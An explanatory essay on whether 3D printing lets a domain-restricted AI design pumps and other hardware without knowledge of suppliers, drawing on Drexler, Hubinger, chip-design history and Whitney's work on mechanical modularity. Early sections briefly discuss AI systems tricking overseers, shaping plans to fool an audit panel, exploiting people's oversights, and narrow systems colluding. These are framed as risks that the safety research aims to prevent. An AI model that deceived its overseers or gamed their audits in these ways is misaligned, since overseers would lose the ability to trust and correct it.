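# Does 3D printing remove the need for supply-chain knowledge in design?

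## Why a design system might need to know about suppliers

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, makes objects by adding material layer by layer from a digital file, without moulds or other tooling specific to the part. It is a form of general-purpose fabrication, in which the same equipment makes many different objects and only the instructions change. Computer-controlled milling is another. These processes bear on the AI safety question of whether an AI system could design useful physical things while knowing nothing about the companies that sell parts and materials.

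Several researchers have proposed domain-restricted AI systems, which would learn a great deal about engineering and little or nothing about people, markets or institutions. Their developers would hope for systems that are good at engineering but poor at manipulation and strategy. However, ordinary engineering depends on commercial facts. Someone who designs a pump picks a motor from a manufacturer's catalogue, sizes the shaft to fit a bearing that is on sale, and chooses screws that the builder can get. If a design system needs the same facts, its developers would have to give it some of the knowledge they meant to withhold. The system might not need these facts if a printer can make most of the parts straight from the design file.

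### Proposals for AI that knows engineering but not people

Eric Drexler set out the most detailed proposal in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). He is an engineer known for early work on molecular nanotechnology, and he wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. He assumes a hard case in which AI systems can rapidly improve other AI systems, nobody can read what those systems contain, commercial pressure ensures that people will use them anyway, and no full solution to controlling them is ready.

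Under those conditions he would begin with a step he calls intelligence distillation. An existing AI system rewrites an AI system, and a metric decides what counts as an improvement. Drexler writes the operation like this, where MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the most compact description of a thing:

`Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI`

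The initial system appears twice because it both does the rewriting and undergoes it. The metric favours the smallest product that can still learn to do a broad set of test tasks, whereas a more usual metric would favour a smarter product. Facts take up room, and a good learner can acquire them later, so the process tends to discard facts and keep the ability to learn. Drexler compares the result to an infant, who knows no words but can learn any language.

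Developers then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one subject. Drexler calls this control over what goes in "knowledge metering". It allows an audit because, if the learner started with almost nothing, a record of its lessons is a fair record of what it was told. Developers can also return each copy to a saved state after every job, so that it doesn't accumulate details across jobs.

The appendix to Drexler's report applies all this to engineering. A user talks to a "chat-and-sketch-bot", a module that handles the user's language and the diagrams of the trade. It passes drawings and tables of performance figures to a specification generator, which turns them into a formal, "essentially physical" description of the task. The design modules receive only this description. Some generate candidate designs, others test them in simulation, and a curator files the good ones in a catalogue,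 which holds the system's own earlier designs, not parts for sale. Another module translates results back for the user. The design modules therefore need no information about who wants the product or why.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave a different set of reasons in their essay "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019). They use "human model" to mean a representation of what people want or how they think, which a system might learn from people's choices or approval. Their main concern is auditing. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network and a panel of people checks the plan. If the system has a model of what people approve of, the plan may look good because the system fitted it to the panel. If it has no such model, the panel's approval is better evidence that the plan is good. They also worry that a bug in a system with a lot of information about human preferences could lead to worse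 outcomes than the same bug in a system without it. A system that can predict people's mistakes and oversights also already has much of what it needs to exploit them.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the plainest form of this idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. Hubinger argues that a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much less able to trick its overseers. He warns that the restriction could severely limit the system's usefulness, although he thinks that work on purely technical problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enormous economic gains. A restricted model might also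 build other models that do reason about the outside world.

All three proposals depend on keeping knowledge out of the system, and Drexler acknowledges how uncertain that is. A system can't infer the vocabulary of Chinese or English from physics, because vocabulary is an accident of history. But if the system is taught samples of informal knowledge about the world, he writes, the extent of what it could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". He adds that developers could combine safe specialist systems into an unsafe whole, and that means-ends reasoning forms a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning.

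Later experiments with language models support the worry about inference. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Treutlein and colleagues trained models on data points that each gave some information about a concept, but not enough to identify it. The models could still learn the concept and use it in new tasks.

Simply omitting knowledge has had better results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. A list of keywords flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss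 of unrelated abilities.

That experiment concerned a fairly distinct subject, and even there the sorting is imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter with 98% recall and 44% precision, so it caught nearly all the unwanted documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Commercial facts would be harder to separate because they appear throughout engineering writing. Filters that drop whole documents work badly on such material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points to earlier findings that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so these filters remove good text along with bad.

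An AI system can be restricted by removing its goals instead of its knowledge. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break dangerous agency down into intelligence (which includes knowledge), the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. They allow that a narrow system might be safe enough to run, but warn that several narrow systems could collude. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has broad knowledge but no goals, and only estimates the probability that an answer is true. LawZero, a research organisation, has since presented a formal safety case for this type of predictor, written by a team that Bengio leads. Supplier facts raise no special difficulty for such a system, and matter only to someone who wants to limit what it knows.

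### Sound designs that nobody can build

Suppose a design module of Drexler's type is given a physical description of a task, such as lifting ten litres of water a minute through two metres using a twelve-volt supply. It finds that the best shaft diameter is 7.3 millimetres and specifies a bearing to match. The physics may be faultless, but the builder then discovers that small bearings are sold in a limited set of sizes, and that 7.3 millimetres is not one of them. No simulation of water flow or stress would have revealed this. A specialist might make a single bearing to order at many times the usual price. Otherwise the shaft has to change, along with the seal around it and the hole in the impeller.

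Engineers try to prevent such failures through design for manufacturability, which means shaping a design so that the available processes can make it reliably and cheaply. They then list every part and material the product needs in a bill of materials. The builder makes some of these parts and buys the others, called bought-in parts, ready-made.

Three kinds of knowledge go into that list:

- **Process knowledge** covers what a given machine and material can make, and with what accuracy and strength. An example is the thinnest wall that a certain printer can produce without leaks.
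- **Catalogue knowledge** covers which standard parts exist, with their dimensions and ratings. An example is that bearings exist with an 8-millimetre bore, a 16-millimetre outer diameter and a width of 5 millimetres.
- **Market knowledge** covers who sells a part or service, at what price, how soon and on what conditions.

Supply-chain knowledge means the catalogue and market kinds taken together.

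By Drexler's own reasoning about vocabulary, a system restricted to physics could not work out the contents of a parts catalogue. Physics explains why a bearing of a certain size will carry a certain load, but not why makers settled on 8 millimetres rather than 7.3. Bearing sizes are like words in this respect, and a design system will know them only if somebody supplies them.

A small electric water pump shows where a design needs each kind of knowledge. The motor turns a shaft, which turns an impeller, a bladed wheel that throws water outward. A housing around the impeller guides the water to an outlet. A bearing holds the shaft steady, a seal keeps water away from the motor, and screws hold everything together.

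| Part | Process knowledge | Catalogue knowledge | Market knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Thinnest watertight wall; accuracy of the pockets that hold other parts | Hose sizes that the inlet and outlet must fit | Source of the raw material |
| Impeller | Thinnest sound blade; strength at speed | None beyond the shaft size | Source of the raw material |
| Shaft | Stiffness and roundness, if the builder makes it | Standard rod diameters, if the builder buys it | Who sells rod, and in what lengths |
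| Bearing | Fit of the pocket around it | Bore, outer diameter, width, load and speed ratings | Price and stock |
| Seal | Smoothness of the surface it rubs on | Size, material, pressure rating | Price, stock, smallest order |
| Motor | Fit of its mounting | Voltage, speed, torque, shaft size, position of the mounting holes | Price, delivery time, whether the maker still offers the model |
| Screws | Whether a thread in the housing will hold | Diameter, length, head | Almost any hardware shop |

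Even a bought-in part requires some process knowledge, because the builder has to make something that fits it. The builder can't use a motor that nobody sells, or one whose mounting holes do not line up with the housing.

Real parts lists also mix printed and bought parts. *The FAST Pump, a low-cost, easy to fabricate, SLA-3D-printed peristaltic pump* describes a laboratory pump whose printed base, lid, shaft and two smaller pieces use about $12 worth of resin. The motor costs $287. The list's source column has only a dash for the printed pieces, but gives a shop's web address for the motor, the coupling, the bearings, the pins and the bolts. One of the bearing entries gives the dimensions (16 by 8 by 5 millimetres), type number, price and seller in a single row. A developer who wanted to train a system on documents like this one, but leave out the market knowledge, would have to remove parts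 of individual rows.

A bought-in part can also be the main part of a machine. *The WOCA negative pressure wound therapy device designed for low resource settings* divides the device's parts into "manufactured" and "procured". A university workshop printed the housing and the canister holder, but the vacuum pump is listed as procured, at €17.84 from an electronics distributor.

### The claim that printing removes the need

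The case for printing as a way out of this difficulty runs in three steps:

1. Printing replaces supplier facts with process facts. A designer who can print a part needs to know what the printer can do, and no longer needs to know who sells the part.
2. Process facts are physical facts, and so they are safe to give to a domain-restricted AI.
3. Therefore the system can stay ignorant of suppliers.

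This looks right for the housing and the impeller. Their shapes are specific to this pump, so no shop would stock them, and before 3D printing the designer would have had to consider a moulding company's tooling and prices. It looks doubtful for the motor, and the bearing, the seal and the screws fall somewhere in between. How far the replacement goes depends on what printers can make, so it differs from part to part.

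The wall thickness at which a printed housing stops leaking is a physical fact, much like a melting point, but in practice such facts are tied to particular products. *Open-source tubing-free impeller pump platform for controlled recirculating fluid flow* gives instructions for printing a pump housing on one named commercial printer, with that maker's software. The pump's designers expect any printer of the same general type to work if it can print an area of 150 by 150 millimetres, though the settings may need adjustment. So some of what they know carries over between machines, and some is specific to one company's printer. A developer could probably remove the brand names and provide the rest as a short list of limits, which engineers call design rules.

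Whether a table of bearing sizes is "safe" also depends on the reason for withholding knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant fear a system that has learned what people approve of, and the table contains very little about that. Hubinger wants training on abstract problems only, which would exclude the table, though more to keep a clean boundary than because bearing sizes would help anyone deceive an overseer. Drexler's concern with inference is the hardest to satisfy, because a long list of standard parts shows which units people use, how large their hands and tools are, and roughly what they build. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly concede that even the abstract puzzles in their own approach carry some information about the people who set them.

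Market knowledge is more serious on any of these views. Prices, delivery terms, minimum orders and the questions a seller asks before shipping all reflect how people and institutions behave, so a system that plans around them is reasoning about people, if only in a small way. This leaves room for a weaker conclusion than the one in the third step. A design system might be safe if it lacked only market knowledge and held a table of standard parts with dimensions and ratings but no sellers or prices. Printing would still help by shortening the table, but safety would not depend on it.

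### What the builder can supply

The argument so far has assumed that all the knowledge must come from the designer. In practice, another person usually helps turn the design into a finished object, and that person can look things up. The designer therefore needs to know only part of what it takes to make the object.

People who publish designs for printed equipment already divide the work this way. *Ender3 3D printer kit transformed into open, programmable syringe pump set* presents a pump intended to need as few purchases as possible. Its designers specify a threaded rod and M5 nuts (a standard metric size) and remark that a hardware store should have them. They used catalogue knowledge to choose M5 and left the choice of shop to the builder, but their choice also relied on a belief about the market, that M5 nuts are easy to find. *Open-source perfusion system for medium-scale fabrication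 of demineralized bone matrix chip grafts* similarly lists screws, nuts and rods as available from any hardware store, but bearings and shaft couplers as available from online sellers or shops that specialise in 3D printers.

A domain-restricted AI could work with a human builder in at least two ways. The builder could choose the parts first and give the system their dimensions, so that it designs, for example, a housing around a motor the builder already has. Or the system could state a requirement instead of a specific part, such as "a bearing for a shaft of about 8 millimetres, able to carry this load at this speed". The builder would find the nearest part on sale and report its dimensions, and the system would adjust the rest of the design. Both arrangements fit Drexler's architecture, because an "essentially physical" description can include a shaft diameter and a pattern of mounting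 holes without mentioning who sells the motor.

The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this would work technically. Their models lacked the knowledge filtered out of their training data but could still use it when a person supplied it with a question. The researchers consider this a weakness because a malicious user could supply it too. But it would be useful to a pump designer, because the system could use the dimensions of one motor for one job without having learned the catalogue. Returning the system to its saved state after each job, as Drexler recommends, would stop it from accumulating knowledge of the market.

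The builder has to know enough to choose a sensible motor, or to see that nothing on the market meets a requirement and the design must change. For a pump with seven kinds of part, this takes an afternoon with a few catalogues. A machine with several thousand parts would need a purchasing department, and each substitution could require another revision of the design. Printing would reduce this work wherever a part could be printed from a file instead of bought. It would also mean that fewer sellers handle the order, so fewer people could notice something wrong with it.

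## When design can be separated from manufacture

Microchips are the clearest case of design separated from manufacture. The factory gives the designer files that describe what it can make, the designer sends back a file that describes a circuit, and the finished chips arrive some weeks later. The designer doesn't need to know how the factory etches silicon or where it buys its chemicals. If pump design could be separated from manufacture in the same way, a domain-restricted AI could design pumps from a fixed body of process knowledge.

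Researchers and public agencies gave chip designers this freedom in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Daniel Whitney, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that mechanical designers can't have an equivalent.

### Design rules

A chip factory builds circuits in patterned layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. A mask, which works like a stencil, sets the pattern for each layer. The designer draws these patterns and has to stay within the factory's limits, because a line that is too thin may break and two lines that are too close together may merge.

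In the 1970s, factory engineers wrote a new book of such limits, often 40 pages or longer, for every process (Conway, 2012, *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*). VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, means putting very large numbers of transistors on one chip. Companies kept these books secret. The physicist Carver Mead, who taught chip design at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), said that "Nobody would let you see their design rules" and that the rules were all much the same (Kuan and West, 2020, *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence*). The companies that designed chips also made them, and an outsider could rarely get a factory to produce even a prototype.

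Lynn Conway was a computer engineer at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and she worked with Mead on a simpler method. In 1977 she asked what the smallest possible set of rules would be. Her answer was to take all of a factory's minimum widths, gaps, extensions and overlaps, find the largest, and halve it to get a unit of length called lambda:

`λ = ½ × max(minimum widths, gaps, extensions, overlaps)`

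She then wrote the rules as multiples of lambda. Lines of polysilicon, one of the conducting layers, had to be at least 2λ wide, and metal lines at least 3λ. In a factory where lambda is 2.5 micrometres, the minimum widths are 5 and 7.5 micrometres. When the factory improves and lambda falls to 2 micrometres, the minimums fall to 4 and 6, and the designer can use the same drawing.

Conway's rules filled two pages. They wasted some space, because a layout based on a single coarse unit can't use every fine detail a factory can make. Conway thought this was acceptable because the number of components that fit on a chip was doubling about every two years, so a designer gained more by moving quickly to the next process than by squeezing a layout into the current one.

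Designers also needed a common way to send their drawings. Each design program produced its own type of file and each mask maker used a different one, so ten programs and ten mask formats could require a hundred translators. Calma, which owned the leading format, refused to share it with Caltech, so Ivan Sutherland, who headed Caltech's computer science department, and two colleagues created an open format, the Caltech Intermediate Form.

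### Cell libraries

A layout that obeys the design rules will probably come out of the factory in the right shape, but the circuit may still not work. Chip designers deal with this by building from cells, small circuits that somebody else has already designed and checked, such as a logic gate. Conway's rules made cells easier to share, because a cell drawn in lambdas could still be used after a newer process replaced the one it was drawn for.

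Making a cell takes a lot of work. *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130 nm Developed by Students* (Castañeda, Recchioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a course at ETH Zurich in which 19 students made 164 cells. For each cell, a student drew the circuit and its layout and used software to work out its electrical behaviour. The student then produced the files that automatic design tools need and tested whether the tools could use the cell in a trial design. Including cells from the instructors, the library has 220. Two chips containing early versions of the library have come back from the factory and passed their first tests.

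Someone who designs with the library can ignore the transistors inside each cell, although their design greatly affects the circuit's area and energy use. The ETH team laid out the same test circuit with its own library and with the one supplied for that factory process. The version using the team's library needed 35% less cell area and 39% less energy, but its clock period was 3% longer. The team attributes the savings to smaller transistors. A designer using the supplied library would still have got a working circuit, though a larger one than necessary.

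A cell library resembles a parts catalogue, except that nobody keeps cells in stock. The factory makes every cell from its drawing, together with the rest of the chip, so a cell can't sell out and the designer doesn't have to order it. The library is a collection of drawings, unlike a table of bearings, which records what companies have chosen to sell. A domain-restricted AI could therefore use the whole library without learning anything about a market.

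### Shared factory runs and the MOSIS service

Somebody still has to deal with the factory. In late 1979 that was Conway's group, which collected designs from students and researchers at universities across the United States and combined them on shared wafers. *VLSI Timeline*, a chronology on a University of Michigan website, reports 82 projects by 124 designers at 12 universities. A Hewlett-Packard laboratory made the wafers, and the packaged chips went out 29 days after the deadline for submitting designs.

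The US defence research agency DARPA then paid for a permanent service, the Metal Oxide Silicon Implementation Service, or MOSIS, which opened in January 1981. Danny Cohen and George Lewicki ran it at the University of Southern California. Cohen and Lewicki (1981), in *MOSIS*, say they wanted to isolate the designer from "all the trivia that fabrication requires". It worked like this:

1. The designer sent a file by electronic mail.
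2. A program checked the file, packed several projects together and prepared the data for the masks.
3. A mask company made the masks, and MOSIS staff drove them to a chip factory.
4. MOSIS tested the finished wafers, cut them up, packaged the chips and posted them to the designers.

MOSIS ordered enough copies to give each designer a better than 90% chance of getting at least two chips without defects in the masks or the silicon. Instead of asking factories for their design rules, Cohen and Lewicki showed them the Mead-Conway rules and said, "Those are OUR design rules. Do you support them?" If a factory wanted exceptions, MOSIS didn't count it as supporting the rules at that size. Designers had to know one set of rules, while MOSIS knew which factories were reliable, how fast they worked and what they charged.

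Errors could still occur in the details that MOSIS handled for designers. On one run, an employee at a mask company retyped a job file and swapped one layer between two chips. Both chips carried the same test patterns, so every electrical test passed, but the devices did not work. No designer could have prevented the error or known where to look for it.

The factories knew little about the designers' work, either. According to a history of DARPA's computing programmes cited in Good Science Project's *MOSIS the 1980s DARPA Silicon Broker*, only the MOSIS office held the electronic designs, and a mask or finished chip was extremely hard to decode. Researchers liked this because a manufacturer might later become a competitor. However, a factory that can't tell what it is making is also unlikely to notice a dangerous order.

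Public money paid for most of this. The Office of Naval Research supported much of Mead's work, and MOSIS received $9 million over twelve months in 1987 and 1988 and spent about three quarters of it on fabrication. Most defence contractors got their chips free, while companies paid full price. A small chip could cost as little as $258 in 1988, while a researcher in the late 1970s might have paid tens of thousands of dollars for a whole wafer.

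Kuan and West argue that established chip companies had little reason to share their methods, because secrecy kept other designers out. DARPA wanted faster progress and more than one supplier. Mead also failed to interest Silicon Valley companies in factories that would make other people's designs. In 1987, the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips helped to fund TSMC, the first company to make only other people's designs. MOSIS still exists as part of a Defense Department programme. James (2026) reports in *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy* that MOSIS signed an agreement with the chip maker GlobalFoundries in July.

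### What a chip designer receives today

A modern chip factory gives its customers a process design kit. Dagastine (2020), writing for GlobalFoundries, lists its contents: design rules and software that checks designs against them, adjustable drawings of transistors and other devices, models of how these behave electrically, and files that let software compare a finished layout with the intended circuit.

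Conway's two pages have grown into kits that can each take up hundreds of gigabytes and contain tens of thousands of files. GlobalFoundries released hundreds of different kits in a single year, and acquired a team of 125 engineers who specialised in writing them. The designer still needs no experience of factory work, but the design software needs a huge amount of data about one company's process. Even with this data, a chip can fail qualification, the testing it must pass before full production. A director at GlobalFoundries told Dagastine that such failures remained "a huge problem" across the industry.

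Access to a kit can also depend on commercial relations. Guthaus, Batten and colleagues write in *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) that only academics with special industry connections can get the files for advanced processes. Universities often refuse to sign the confidentiality agreements, which cover issues such as ownership of ideas, export control and liability. MOSIS stopped making free chips for university classes in 2020.

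Older processes are easier to use because some of their kits are public. Google led an effort to publish the kit for a process at the American factory SkyWater, and anyone can download it without a confidentiality agreement, as *Enabling Capabilities for Infrastructure and Workforce in Electronics and ASICs* (2022) explains. The ETH students used a similar open kit from IHP, a German research institute. A developer could give a kit like this to a domain-restricted AI after removing little more than the factory's name. With a closed kit, people would have to negotiate the contract before giving the AI the files.

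### Whitney's case that machines are different

About fifteen years before he wrote *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2002), Whitney had DARPA funding for research on designing complicated mechanical products. DARPA then shifted its interest to chips, and his sponsors urged his group to copy chip designers' methods. He replied in a 1996 article, which the 2002 paper updates, that physics made this impossible.

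Whitney's figures help explain the sponsors' enthusiasm. About 300 people could design a processor with 3 million "parts" and bring it to full production in three years. A car with about 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people about four years. An airliner with 3 million parts might take 5,000 people five years. That is 25,000 person-years for the airliner and 900 for the processor, with the same nominal number of parts. The figures are old, since Whitney's information about chips comes mainly from interviews and talks in 1994 and 1995, and a large processor now has tens of billions of transistors.

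The comparison is also too favorable to chips, because their millions of parts are copies of a few types. In a machine, engineers have to design thousands of parts individually. Whitney gives five reasons they can't avoid this.

Machines carry much more power than chips because they need it to do physical work. In a chip, only the logical meaning of a voltage matters. A five-volt circuit treats anything between 0 and 0.5 volts as a zero, so a small disturbance isn't passed on. A machine's most dangerous side effects, such as vibration, heat and wear, can be about as powerful as its main function. Engineers must balance the rotor of a jet engine to within about 0.01 per cent, or it will explode. Whitney says mechanical designers often spend more time on side effects than on the product's main function.

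Mechanical parts also push back on whatever drives them. When the impeller in a water pump meets resistance, the motor slows and draws more current. Whitney calls this back-loading. It hardly happens in a chip, because each element takes almost no power from the one before it. Electrical engineers describe this with impedance, roughly the resistance a component offers to a signal, and the impedances of connected elements in a chip differ by six or seven orders of magnitude. Whitney says that for a turbine and propeller to differ that much, the turbine would have to be the size of a house and the propeller the size of a small cooling fan.

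A mechanical part usually does several jobs. The case of a car's automatic transmission holds fluid, reduces noise, keeps the gears and shafts in position, carries the driving load, and supports the output shafts and suspension. If engineers used a separate part for each job, the car would be too big, heavy or wasteful of energy. But a case designed for one car won't suit the next, so engineers have to redesign it. A logic gate, by contrast, only performs logic, so designers can reuse it unchanged.

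Because of back-loading, a mechanical part behaves differently once it is inside a machine. Engineers always test engines and transmissions against a load, because the way they run free doesn't reliably predict how they will run in use. Mechanical engineers therefore can't check a part once and then reuse it from a library, as chip designers do with cells. They have to design the part and the machine together, then check the part again in place.

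Interfaces that carry high power are also harder to standardise. The pins that connect a disk drive to a computer undergo more force when someone plugs them in than when they carry data, so they are much larger than the signal requires. Manufacturers can therefore agree on a standard shape without making the computer worse. A joint that carries high power has no spare size, and making it larger would add weight and take up space, so engineers design it for the particular machine.

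Segalman, Ortiz and Wesner reach a similar view in *Why Mechanical Subsystems Are Difficult to Integrate*, drawing on their work at Sandia National Laboratories and the telecommunications company Lucent. They point out that parts affect one another through vibration, heat and mass even when their functions are unrelated. If an engineer moves one component in a spinning spacecraft, others have to move to keep the spacecraft balanced. A radar engineer can protect a sensitive receiver by switching it off while the transmitter sends a pulse, but engineers cannot switch off a part's mass to stop it from affecting other parts.

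### How far the argument reaches

Whitney allows some exceptions. Fasteners, motors, valves, pipe fittings and finishes such as paint are usually catalogue items, and their makers seldom design them for a particular product. They are the closest thing mechanical design has to a cell library. But unlike cells, they are goods for sale, so designers still need to know what the catalogues offer.

He also writes that standard parts in machines do only supporting jobs, while engineers design the main working parts specially. That is true of a jet engine but not of a small pump, whose main working part, the motor, comes from a catalogue. He explains the difference himself when he says that modular design sometimes works, but not under severe limits on weight, space or energy. A pump on a laboratory bench can have a larger motor and a heavier bracket than it needs. His argument is therefore strong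 for aircraft and engines, but much weaker for the laboratory equipment that people already print.

Chips do not match the ideal perfectly either. Whitney notes that packing too many hot components together can cause heat-related faults that checks of individual components would not reveal, so designers then have to test the whole system.

His argument also leaves open whether a designer needs to know about suppliers. Vibration, heat and back-loading are physical effects, and an AI system could learn to calculate them without any information about suppliers. But fatigue, cracks and corrosion can depend on details that Whitney describes as "too small to model or even detect", so design rules alone would not be enough. Somebody would also have to build and test prototypes and give the system the results.

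Because the parts affect one another, a human builder who chose the bought-in parts might have to report far more than their dimensions, and repeat some tests after changing a motor. Two motors with the same shaft, speed and mounting holes may vibrate differently or give off different amounts of heat. Whitney warns that when the parts of a product are closely tied together, a company can't easily switch between suppliers of "the same" module.

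### Does 3D printing weaken his case?

3D printing weakens one part of Whitney's argument. He contrasts chip factories, which can make an endless variety of products with the same equipment, with mechanical factories, which at high volumes are set up for one design or a few variations. He explains that each process makes only one item at the component level, and that the variety of chips comes from how designers connect these items. A 3D printer doesn't fit this description, since one machine can make both a pump housing and an impeller. Computer-controlled milling was already an exception when he wrote, although a milling machine needs different cutters and clamps for different parts.

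Printing does not remove the coupling between parts. A printed impeller loads the motor just as a moulded one does, and a printed housing still has to hold water, keep the shaft straight and withstand vibration. Printing may even increase the coupling. Whitney lists rapid prototyping, the usual name for printing at the time, among the techniques that let engineers make more integrated parts. If a designer prints the housing, motor bracket and bearing pocket as one piece, the builder has fewer screws to buy. But that piece now does several jobs, and a change to one can interfere with the others, so the design is further from the chip model even though it depends less on suppliers.

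Chip designers can usually rely on the factory to make the shape correctly and on a tested component to behave the same way in the finished product. With 3D printing, designers can rely only on getting the correct shape, and only if they follow the printer's design rules on matters like wall thickness.

### Circuit boards and machined parts

A circuit board is an insulating sheet with copper tracks that connect electronic components. The designer sends the board maker files describing the copper pattern and holes, and the maker doesn't need to know what the circuit does. Circuit boards were made from files early on. Kuan and West mention that when Mead looked for a way to mechanise chip-making, he adapted a plotter that defence contractors were already using to make circuit boards.

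The bare board gets its function from chips, resistors and connectors that someone has to buy. Each part needs copper pads in the right places, so if a chip becomes unavailable and its replacement has a different pin arrangement, the designer has to redraw part of the board. Whitney's diagram of electronic design includes a library that holds a simulation model and a mechanical description of every component. This library is useful in the same way as a cell library, but most of its entries represent parts that can sell out.

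A design system could hold the exact size and rating of every component on a board and still give no warning of shortages or counterfeits. Guthaus and colleagues cite a forecast that the chip shortage of the early 2020s would cost the car industry $60 billion in revenue, and an estimate that 15% of the spare electronic parts bought by the US Defense Department are counterfeit.

Machining is closer to printing. A customer sends a drawing or 3D model to a workshop, where a machinist or a program chooses the cutters, the order of the cuts and how to hold the part. In 2002 Whitney wrote that manufacturers could generate tooling or processes directly from a design file only in special cases, and usually had to re-enter the data by hand. Software has since taken over much of this work.

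The designer still has to think about the cutter, which must be able to reach every surface and, because it is round, leaves rounded inside corners. A pump housing with a closed, curved channel may have to be machined in two halves so the cutter can reach the channel, and the design then needs a bought-in seal and screws to join them.

Designers also need some catalogue knowledge of raw materials. A workshop can cut flat parts from sheet metal to almost any outline, but their thickness depends on what sheet suppliers sell. A designer who wants steel 2.7 millimetres thick may have the same trouble as one who wants a bearing for a 7.3-millimetre shaft.

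| Process | What the designer can usually ignore | What the designer or builder must still know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip made with a process design kit | How the factory makes each layer; the transistors inside each cell | The kit's rules and models; heat in dense designs; contract terms for advanced processes |
| Circuit board | How the maker forms the copper tracks and drills the holes | Size, pins and ratings of every component; whether each one is genuine and on sale |
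| Machined or sheet-cut part | The exact order of cuts | Where a cutter can reach; standard sizes of raw material; how the part behaves in the machine |
| 3D-printed part | Moulds and other tooling made for one part | The printer's design rules; how the part behaves in the machine; which other parts to buy |

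## What printing removes from the supply chain

Printing can reduce a designer's need for supplier knowledge because it requires no part-specific tooling, can produce a single copy, and lets the designer merge several parts into one. It also lets a company store a file instead of spare parts. How much each of these saves depends on prices and quantities.

### Tooling and the break-even quantity

To make a plastic housing by injection moulding, a company first cuts a metal mould and then forces molten plastic into it. The mould is expensive, but each housing after that costs very little. A printer needs no mould, but every housing takes up machine time and uses costly feedstock, the powder, filament or resin that the printer consumes. At some quantity the two methods cost the same:

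`n* = T / (c_print − c_mould)`

`T` is the cost of the tooling, and `c_print` and `c_mould` are the costs of one printed part and one moulded part. The formula comes from setting the cost of n printed parts, `c_print × n`, equal to the cost of n moulded parts, `T + c_mould × n`.

Suppose the mould costs $20,000, a printed housing costs $30 and a moulded one costs $2. Each moulded housing saves $28, so the mould pays for itself after about 714 housings (20,000 / 28).

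| Housings | Total cost if printed | Total cost if moulded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $20,002 |
| 100 | $3,000 | $20,200 |
| 714 | $21,420 | $21,428 |
| 5,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 |

The quantity depends on how many people want the pump, T is a toolmaker's quotation, and the costs per part depend on wages and the price of plastic, so none of these figures can be worked out from physics. The process also affects the shape, because a moulded housing needs slightly tapered walls to slide out of the mould. The designer therefore has to know which process the builder will use before finishing the drawing, and that choice depends on market knowledge.

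The break-even point can also move a long way in a few years. *Chain Reaction* (Brown, 2018), a feature in the magazine *Mechanical Engineering*, cites Terry Wohlers, a consultant to the 3D-printing industry. According to Wohlers, moulding used to become cheaper after a few thousand parts, but an HP printer could make about 100,000 copies of a small spindle with two gears before moulding made sense. With a $20,000 mould, that would mean each printed spindle cost only 20 cents more than a moulded one, a far smaller difference than for a $30 housing.

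Wohlers also estimated that post-processing, the work done on a part after printing, makes up 70% of its cost. If the $30 in the example covered only the printing, the finished housing would cost $100 and the break-even quantity would fall to about 204. Someone who knew the printer well but not the cost of finishing would wrongly choose to print an order of 500.

For very small quantities, though, the exact prices hardly matter. Moulding ten pumps is cheaper than printing them only if the mould costs less than $280, far below a normal price. A domain-restricted AI could therefore assume printing for prototypes and one-off equipment. For larger runs, a person who knew the quantity and the quoted prices could tell it to design for moulding instead, without giving it those facts.

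Printing also suits designs that are likely to change. If engineers mould the housing and revise it three times, they may have to pay for a new or altered mould each time, so each version has to sell enough copies to cover its tooling. Steve Taub of GE Ventures, the investment arm of General Electric, told Brown that printing lets the company upgrade products faster and with less risk because it doesn't have to invest in tooling.

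### Single copies

The formula treats the cost of a printed part as fixed, which is only roughly true. *Impact of Additive Manufacturing on Supply Chain Complexity* (Khajavi, Flores Ituarte and colleagues, 2020) explains that the cost per part falls until the printer's chamber is full and then stays the same. An impeller printed alone can be expensive because its cost includes the whole run.

A service bureau, a company that prints parts to order from customers' files, can print several customers' parts together, so a customer doesn't have to order a large batch. The customer still has to find a bureau and accept its price.

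Printing single copies is most useful when every copy is different. Khajavi and colleagues give the example of Phonak, whose hearing-aid shells used to be shaped by hand to fit each customer's ear. Making a separate mould for each ear would be impractical. Printing made the shells faster to produce and more accurate, and the company can replace a failed one without starting again.

The same researchers studied Launzer, an online shop that sold action figures and jewellery. Customers could change the size, colour and material, and a service bureau printed each order, so Launzer needed no moulds or stock of finished goods and had no minimum orders to meet. It closed at the end of 2015 because business was slow and the owners of the characters would not allow enough changes to the designs.

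### Part consolidation

Part consolidation means redesigning several assembled parts as one printed part. This removes the joints between them and the screws, welds and seals they needed. The printed part can have a shape that a mould or a cutter could not produce, such as a block with curved internal channels.

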